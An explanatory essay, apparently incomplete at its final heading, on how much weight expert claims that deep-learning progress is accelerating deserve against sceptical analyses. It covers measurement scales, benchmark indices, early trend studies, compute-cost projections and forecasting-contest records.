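# How much weight expert claims of accelerating progress in deep learning deserve against sceptical analyses

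## What it means to say that progress is accelerating

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems from neural networks, programs made up of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Engineers give a network examples rather than hand-written rules, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its answers improve. The method transformed image recognition from 2012 onwards and underlies today's chatbots and coding agents. The most capable systems come from a few companies known as frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell.

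People at AI companies often say that progress is speeding up, and some prominent academics agree. Other analysts look at test scores, costs or everyday work and conclude that the pace is steady, or that the speed-up is narrow or illusory. Outsiders who cannot inspect the models have to decide how much weight to give the testimony relative to the analyses. Much of the disagreement is about what "speeding up" means.

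Much of the evidence on both sides comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests. The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks plus a scoring rule, such as the fraction completed. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 hard mathematics problems, and a model that solves half of them scores 50%. If a new model gains 20 points at once, the score alone doesn't show whether it has become better at mathematics generally or has acquired one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

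### Fast, exponential, accelerating

Calling progress fast means comparing it with something else, such as other technologies or the speed at which governments can respond. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made such a comparison in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The report in the title is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for policymakers. They noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. They wrote that capabilities were advancing "quickly and steadily", which describes fast progress rather than acceleration, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily confuse the two.

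Progress is exponential when some quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A quantity that triples every year traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis is a multiplication. A stronger claim is that the factor itself has increased. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, claims that the length of task AI models can complete grew by a factor of about 3 a year before 2024 and has grown by a factor of about 10 a year since.

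Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. The definition has to include the scale because a quantity that triples at regular intervals is accelerating if measured in absolute units, but progressing at a constant rate if measured in multiples.

The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) and found growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 8 times, annualised, in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased, which would have happened even if both companies had kept growing at the same rates as before.

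### One set of errors, three verdicts

Suppose that an image-recognition program mislabels 16% of pictures in its first year, then 8%, 4% and 2%.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Times the error has halved | Pictures per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 3 | 50 |

The same results can accurately be described as slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on the measure. Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, then 4, then 2, which looks like slowing progress. The error rate halves every year, which looks like a steady pace. The number of pictures the program processes per mistake rises by 6.25, then 12.5, then 25, so on that measure progress is accelerating.

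Shrinking gains in accuracy do not necessarily mean that progress is slowing. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must shrink near that ceiling however well the field is doing. In *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin (2017) wrote that image recognition was slowing down because the yearly gains in accuracy were shrinking, then added a correction at the top of the post. Three weeks later, in *More on Progress in Image Recognition* (2017), Constantin redrew the data using the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount each time the error halves, and most of the apparent slowdown disappeared.

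One partial defence is to try several scales and see whether the conclusion holds on each. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does this for the most famous jump in the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet competition, whereas every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts checked the raw error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found that the jump equalled no more than ten years of earlier progress on any of them. This is a weak test because the earlier trend consisted of only two years of results, but the conclusion does not depend on which of the three scales is used.

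Sometimes a system's use determines the right scale for measuring its progress. Someone sorting holiday photographs will hardly notice the error rate falling from 4% to 2%, but the change matters a great deal to someone who needs fifty pictures in a row labelled correctly with no human check. If mistakes are independent, it raises the chance of getting all fifty right from about 13% to 36%. That chance was about 1.5% the year before it reached 13%, and close to zero the year before that. "AI capability" in general has no specific use of this kind, so there is no scale for it that everyone has to accept.

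### An attempt at a common scale

Single benchmarks have another drawback, which is that they wear out. Within a year or two the best models score close to 100%, and after that the test cannot tell a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks into one long ruler. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It rests on one equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

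$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100% as capability increases. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The fit does not use release dates.

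Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between models are still informative, as are changes in the slope of the trend. In Epoch AI's figures, the 20-point difference between these two models corresponds to a rise from 7% to 87% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics, but from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath.

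Progress on this scale has accelerated. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. But it describes the advance since the 2024 acceleration as linear, meaning that the rate has been steady. Evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 is often used to support the different claim that it is accelerating now.

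Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals in the way that degrees Celsius do. Ten ECI points near 100 equal ten points near 140 only because of the S-shaped curve in the equation, and a different curve would space the models differently. The mix of tests may also affect the slope. Many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding arrived around the same time as the reasoning models, which were good at both, so part of the 2024 bend may come from the change in benchmarks. Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. These problems weaken precise comparisons of slope much more than they weaken the ordering of models, which would be nearly the same under most reasonable curves.

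### Who makes the claim, and what sceptics deny

A company leader sees the most of what the firm has built, but also gains the most when investors and customers believe in it. Working researchers use the models every day, but mostly within one project, and they tend to report impressions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the report's survey of model use was little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR found problems with the survey's sample and framing, and its earlier research had found that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Outside evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI run tests and publish methods that others can criticise. Forecasters use all of this to make dated predictions, which can be checked when the date arrives.

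The sceptics also disagree among themselves. Some find no acceleration at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether straight lines or faster-growing curves better predict later data on four measures. Three of the measures curved upwards. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

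Other sceptics accept that the trend steepens but attribute this to how progress is measured. Where the break in the trend is placed can greatly change the estimated acceleration. Anthropic has its own version of the index (AECI), which adds internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the company's figures for the trend up to Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Progress speeds up in both cases, but the larger factor is based on only two months of growth after the break.

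A third conclusion is that the speed-up is real but limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, so together they provide much less evidence than three independent measures would. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks in general need tasks with a clear pass or fail, and so tend to leave out the messiness of real work.

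Finally, an analyst may accept that progress has sped up but attribute it to rising spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of such spending and can no longer grow from a small base. An analyst who holds this view can accept a laboratory's report of acceleration today but would dispute a forecast that assumes it will continue.

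### When a statement carries information

Someone who hears a laboratory's chief executive announce that progress is accelerating should ask how likely the announcement would have been if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The weight a statement deserves is the factor by which it should multiply the listener's odds on the claim. Suppose an executive would announce that progress is accelerating with probability 0.95 if it were and 0.90 if it were not. The ratio is about 1.06, so the listener learns almost nothing from the announcement, even though the executive may be sincere and right. If a cautious researcher would say the same thing with probabilities 0.60 and 0.15, the ratio is 4. A critic who announces every year that AI has hit a wall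 also provides little evidence, because the critic would probably say so whether or not it were true.

An alarm from a statistical test also has a likelihood ratio. Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations and tested it on synthetic data. It usually detected a sudden doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm 38% of the time on average when the rate hadn't changed. So even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That makes an alarm useful evidence, and Ho and colleagues advise combining it with other evidence.

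Detailed figures are generally better evidence than general remarks, because they could have come out differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026, says the company's AI agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A firm that wanted only to impress would probably have left out the 25%, but OpenAI still chose which measurements to publish.

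### Why the problem is hard

Insiders can see models and data that outsiders cannot, and this sometimes decides the question. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discussed METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that, from public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up with no other change in the rate of progress. Once Anthropic's unreleased models were added to the chart, that argument no longer held, and the estimated speed-up was about 1.9 times. A sceptic with a faultless method but only public data could have got this wrong. Outsiders also could not fully check the correction, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

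The same insiders have an interest in what other people believe, because a reputation for rapid progress attracts customers, whose money buys the computing power for the next model. Developers also choose which benchmark results to announce, which is why Epoch AI supplements company figures with its own tests. Outside evaluators have ties to the developers too. METR receives access to models, and free use of them, from companies it assesses, and Google DeepMind paid for the work of Ho and colleagues and employs two of the five authors. These interests do not make the results wrong, and an outsider who ignored everyone with a stake in the answer would also ignore most of the people who have seen the unreleased models.

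## Early studies of deep learning trends, 2017 to 2021

Disputes about the pace of deep learning in its first decade are easier to judge than current ones, because the outcome is known. In January 2017 Sarah Constantin published *Performance Trends in AI*, a post that later needed a correction about image recognition. To find out how much deep learning had improved on older methods, Constantin collected published scores in several fields, plotted them by year and looked for a break in the trend where neural networks took over. If deep learning had helped in every field, most of the charts should have shown such a break.

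### Constantin's charts

The clearest breaks from earlier trends were in perception. Accuracy on ImageNet jumped in 2012 with AlexNet, and AI Impacts later estimated that the jump equalled three to six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale used. In speech recognition, the error rate on ordinary conversation had been levelling off well above 10% until 2011, when it dropped suddenly after researchers combined deep networks with the older statistical models. By 2016, Microsoft's system got 6.3% of words wrong on a standard set of recorded phone calls.

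Handwritten digits were a less clear case. On MNIST, a set of scanned digits, convolutional networks (the type AlexNet later used) were already among the best methods in 1998, with error rates of 0.7% to 0.8%, so the chart had little earlier trend to compare later progress with. The record error rate fell to 0.4% within five years, took about ten more years to reach 0.23%, and had since fallen to 0.21%.

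Constantin found that game-playing programs had improved fast, but not obviously because of deep learning. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead can expect ten times the opponent's score. The best programs' ratings had risen in a roughly straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 that came with faster hardware and a conventional search program, Rybka. Giraffe, a deep-learning engine from 2015, was rated 2412, about the level of the engines of the late 1990s. Constantin thought it quite possible that such engines would improve with tuning.

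DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was much stronger than its predecessors, but it also used much more hardware and data. Constantin cited the researcher Miles Brundage, who had argued that AlphaGo was not very surprising given those resources. The AlphaGo team's own tests supported this view, since multiplying the hardware by a given factor added at most a constant number of Elo points. For Atari video games, scores relative to a professional human tester seemed to be growing exponentially, but Constantin had no results from before deep learning to compare them with.

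Progress in machine translation was hard to judge from BLEU scores, which rate a translation from 0 to 1 by how much its words and phrases overlap with a reference translation. The best Arabic-to-English score in the OpenMT contest was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.40 in 2012, so the older systems showed no clear upward trend. Google's neural system of 2016 had unremarkable scores of 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, but human judges rated its output 60% to 87% better. Constantin concluded that BLEU might be a poor match for quality and left the question open.

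That left three language tasks with a history long enough to plot. The first was the analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in which a student picks the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair. Scores had climbed steadily to about the level of the average college applicant without any deep learning. *Domain and Function* (2013) reports scores of 56.1% for the best earlier program and 57.0% for applicants on a standard set of 374 questions. The second task was picking out sentences that answer a question. Neural networks were first used for it in 2014 and had not jumped ahead of the best methods of 2013. The third was recognising paraphrases, where the top method was matrix factorisation, an older statistical technique.

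Constantin concluded that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in images and speech but not in strategy games or language, and suggested that it might suit sensory data better than symbols and concepts. Constantin also found no evidence that the deep learning algorithms of the time were heading towards general AI in the near future, but left open whether such algorithms could ever be general. Constantin found no estimates of trends in how well systems transferred skills between domains.

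The correction affected only the conclusion about images. For the February 2017 follow-up, Constantin took results on six image datasets from a crowdsourced collection and plotted the error rates on a logarithmic scale. Results kept improving on every dataset, with the possible exception of MNIST, and some followed a clear straight line. The MNIST slowdown still appears on this scale because the error rate took longer to halve the second time than the first.

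In the follow-up, Constantin also predicted that developers could get steady but not accelerating gains on narrow tasks, at least for a while, by using the same methods with more hardware. Constantin based this on returns to computing power, which looked roughly constant on the new scale.

### What researchers were reporting

Most machine-learning researchers who answered a survey in 2016 thought that progress had sped up. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, and received 352 responses. They reported that 67% said progress was faster in the second half of their career, while 10% said it was faster in the first half.

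The question was narrower than this summary suggests. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents to name the research area they had worked in longest, divide their time in it into two halves, and choose the half in which "your area" had progressed faster. They judged machine learning as a whole only if they gave that as their area. Each respondent saw a random selection of the survey's questions, and the set containing this one drew 111 responses, not 352.

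The median career was six years, so for a typical respondent the second half ran from about 2013 to 2016, when deep learning was spreading from image recognition into other fields. If the arrival of neural networks caused a single jump in an area during those years, and progress then returned to its old pace, respondents would still have been right to answer "the second half". The 67% is good evidence that something had changed recently, but either a single jump or a lasting rise in the rate of progress could explain it.

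Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, had been asking a similar question informally since 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether they had noticed any acceleration. His own estimate, for work related to probability, was 5% to 10% with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. Later that year, Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and both also saw no acceleration.

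People have often taken these polls to show that progress was not speeding up. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table underneath, which AI Impacts kept updating, has four. The dates are informative:

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Change in pace over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and colleagues | Probability in AI | None |
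| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | None |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | Faster, in the last 5 years |
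| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | Faster, in the last 5 years only |

Nobody in Hanson's polls reported acceleration in 2012, but the last three people to answer the question all did. The sample is tiny and Hanson met the respondents by chance, so the pattern could be luck. Still, it fits the 2016 survey much better than the polls' reputation suggests. Kautz's answer is particularly interesting because it concerned language, and less than a year later Constantin's charts showed no break in the trend there.

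The two groups disagreed far more about how much progress had been made than about whether its pace had changed. At a constant pace, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years needs 400 years to cover all of it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied this arithmetic to both sets of answers. The median time to human-level AI, counted from 2020, was 372 years for Hanson's respondents and 36 years for the 2016 survey's. Experience explains part of the gap. In the survey, the answers of respondents with under ten years in their area implied 24 years, while those of respondents with at least twenty years implied 142, though only eight people were in that group. The more experienced researchers may have remembered a long slow period that newcomers had missed, or newcomers may have overestimated the progress they had seen.

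Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed a related mismatch. Experts in other surveys expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but people in most subfields reported covering only 5% or 10% of the distance in the previous twenty, with little sign of acceleration. For both to be right, progress would have to average roughly five to ten times its past speed. Deferring to experts in 2015 therefore could not settle how fast the field was progressing, because their answer depended on which question they were asked.

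### The price of halving an error

The next major sceptical analysis, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022), argued that progress depended so heavily on computing power that continuing along current lines would soon become unaffordable.

Part of the argument is theoretical. Prediction error can usually fall no faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. Modern networks have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so four times the data also means a network about four times as large. The computing needed for training is proportional to the network's size multiplied by the amount of data. Halving the error should therefore take at least 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing.

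Real systems did much worse than this minimum. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues fitted the line

$$\log(1/\text{error}) = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{computing})$$

and in the revised version found β to be about 0.08. Computing then grows as the 12.5th power of performance (1 divided by 0.08), and halving the error takes 2 to the power 12.5, or more than 5,000 times as much. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,500 to 17,500 times. Computing explained 71% of the variation in performance between models.

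This is the same kind of straight line that Constantin had described in 2017. Each time computing is multiplied by a given factor, error falls by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Constantin called the returns constant, while Thompson and colleagues saw rising costs. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how fast the supply of computing can grow and who is willing to pay for it.

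The first version of the paper extended the trend lines to lower error rates and converted the computing required into dollars. The table below compares its cheaper projections with the best results listed in the revision two years later. For object detection and translation, "error" means 100 minus the benchmark score.

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Projected cost in dollars | Error in 2022 |
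|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image recognition) | 11.5% | 5% | 10¹¹ | 9.0% |
| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | 10¹⁵ | 36.7% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 6.5% | 2% | 10³⁵ | 5.4% |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10¹⁵ | 53.6% |

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They argued that the targets were out of reach unless methods became much more efficient, which is milder than the psychologist Gary Marcus's later claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. None of the four targets had been met by 2022.

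But the curves themselves were far off in two of the four cases. Intermediate points on the same power laws imply that the 2022 result in object detection should have cost about $100 billion, and the one in named-entity recognition about $5 billion. Nobody spent anything like that on either task, so better methods must have produced much of the improvement. Saying that the projections assumed fixed methods does not fully excuse the error, because the curves were fitted to models from different years and so already included the usual rate of invention.

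The revision also relied on sparse data. It drew on 1,527 papers, but few of them reported how much computing they had used. For object detection, only 13 models had usable figures on training hardware, yet the projection extended the trend across nine more powers of ten.

Progress in translation did stall, as the curve implied, but the target made little sense because a correct translation loses BLEU points if its wording differs from the reference. A BLEU "error" of 53.6% therefore does not mean that half of the translation is wrong.

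Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, later studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). They cite an estimate of nine months for image recognition. At the nine-month rate, the 100,000-fold shortfall that Thompson and colleagues had calculated for the ImageNet target would close in twelve or thirteen years with no increase in computing.

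Thompson and colleagues were right that progress depended on computing. Ho and colleagues found that growth in computing had contributed even more than better algorithms to progress in language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gains in efficiency appear only in large training runs. For small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a field that had stopped buying more computing would also have lost most of the benefit of its new algorithms. Thompson and colleagues were wrong to expect this dependence to limit progress soon, because the computing used to train notable models kept growing about fourfold a year.

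### Why the charts missed language models

Constantin's doubts about language were the first to turn out wrong. Later in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. In May 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported results on the same 374 analogy questions that researchers had used for years. GPT-3 answered 65.2% correctly when its prompt included a few solved examples, compared with 57% for the average college applicant.

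Even this result would have looked modest on Constantin's chart. It was nine points above a record that had stood for more than a decade, roughly what a continued slow climb would have produced. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 53.7%, and *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) points out that this was no better than a 2005 method that did not use deep learning. An analyst watching only this benchmark could have concluded in 2020 that deep learning still offered little in language.

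The change was in the range of tasks that one model could do. Earlier programs were built to solve analogies or similar problems. GPT-3 had learned to predict text, and its developers tried analogies as one unusual task among many. Charts of individual tasks cannot show this change, because each records only the best score, not whether the same system holds several of them. Constantin had looked for data on transfer between domains and found none, so the post correctly identified the missing measurement. But it was a mistake to treat the lack of evidence for generality, even tentatively, as a sign of where the technology was going.

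Early experiments on small budgets would also have understated the transformer's advantage, which grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the type of neural network that had been standard for language until then. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. GPT-3's performance on the analogy test similarly depended on size, with the full model beating a version with a thirteenth as many parameters by more than 10%.

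Thompson and colleagues had less of an excuse, because the GPT-3 paper and research on how language models improve with scale were already out when they published their first version in July 2020. The forum thread *preprint the computational limits of deep learning* records a critic's complaint at the time that they had ignored the earlier work on scaling. The 2022 revision acknowledges that work but still leaves out generative language models, because it covers only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. That rule made the error rates comparable but excluded the systems for which developers were proving most willing to pay for more computing.

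Language models also show diminishing returns. The scaling laws that Ho and colleagues use have the same general form as the curves for image recognition. A language model's prediction error falls as a power of its size and of its training data, so each further reduction requires a larger increase in size or data than the last. But small reductions in that error came with abilities that smaller models lacked, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Slightly better prediction may therefore make a language model useful for work that nobody had thought to test, while gains on a fixed benchmark are limited to the mistakes that remain.

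The researchers who reported acceleration in 2016 did not predict this either. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, they expected machines to write high-school essays better than people by 2026, and gave even odds of all human jobs being automated only after about 120 years. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Their report that the pace had picked up was a better guide to the next few years than Constantin's charts, but it gave no hint that the change would show most in language.

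## Forecasts of benchmark scores by experts, superforecasters and trend lines

The researchers in the 2016 survey mostly gave dates for events decades away, so few of their forecasts can be checked yet. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The two most relevant here are MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from school to professional level.

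### Steinhardt's contest

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central guess. These were the central forecasts for the first year, with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
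| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought startlingly fast. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, passed 50% three years earlier than they expected.

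The size of the miss was partly luck. Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had released the result a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. The prizes were also small, at roughly $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which did not have that software limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so better pay and better software would not have prevented the surprise.

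Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though his evidence was limited because none of them had registered a forecast. He had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he thought the typical researcher expected even slower progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

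Steinhardt changed his mind about the experts a year later. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts he published in July 2022 for June 2023 with those of other forecasters. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-4. These were near the middle of his forecast distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU, although they had a month longer and could read his published reasoning. He had warned that their central MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74%.

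Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then the AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last. The lower half of this ranking is uncertain because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he judged its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts for that year rather than against results. The ranking is also weak evidence for deferring to specialists, since a crowd that anyone can join shared first place.

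He attributes the experts' improvement to how they gave their views. The researchers he had criticised in 2022 had been talking informally in hallways, whereas those he praised in 2023 had written down numbers and stood to gain a little by being right. Experts who volunteer for such exercises may also be better informed than those who don't. On either explanation, a researcher's recorded probability deserves more weight than the same researcher's remark that progress is fast or slow.

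Later scores made the original forecasts look even more cautious. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by June 2025. A Metaculus question opened by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

### The tournament of 2022

Steinhardt drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. The participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

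By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI. One of these concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The last asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

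| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The last column is a likelihood ratio, here the factor by which an outcome was more probable on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

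$$\frac{0.214}{0.093}\times\frac{0.25}{0.072}\times\frac{0.435}{0.201}\times\frac{0.086}{0.023}\approx 65$$

Someone who initially favoured neither group would then be more than 98% sure that the experts had the more accurate view of AI.

The four outcomes were not independent, though, because they all depended largely on how much better language models would get at working through text. Treating them as independent also implies that the experts gave the full set of outcomes a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. It is hard to believe that anyone held those views. A superforecaster told in 2022 that an AI would reach Olympiad gold within three years would surely have become almost certain of a high MATH score.

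The opposite assumption is that the outcomes were tied as closely as possible, so that whenever the least likely one happened, the other three did too. The chance of all four is then the chance of Olympiad gold, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio is 3.7. The right ratio depends on how strongly each group thought the outcomes were connected. Forecasters weren't asked this, but the ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65. A ratio of 3.7 moves someone from even odds to 79% in favour of the experts, which is a reason to lean towards them without dismissing the superforecasters.

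Part of the experts' lead may also have come from knowing about more recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, a score barely above what Minerva had just achieved. The Minerva result appeared close to the deadline for that round, and Steinhardt noted that the experts may have seen it in time. Specialists do have an advantage in keeping up with new results, but an outsider can gain it by reading the same papers.

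Another possible explanation for the AI experts' greater accuracy is that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. The climate forecasts fit this explanation. The experts' central forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster technical progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Two fields are too few to establish that specialists tend to be optimistic, but the possibility is a reason to give the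 AI experts less credit for insight.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. Only a small share of the questions were about AI, and many of the others were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of biological or nuclear weapons. Forecasters from either group could do well on those by giving low probabilities.

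### Where trend lines win

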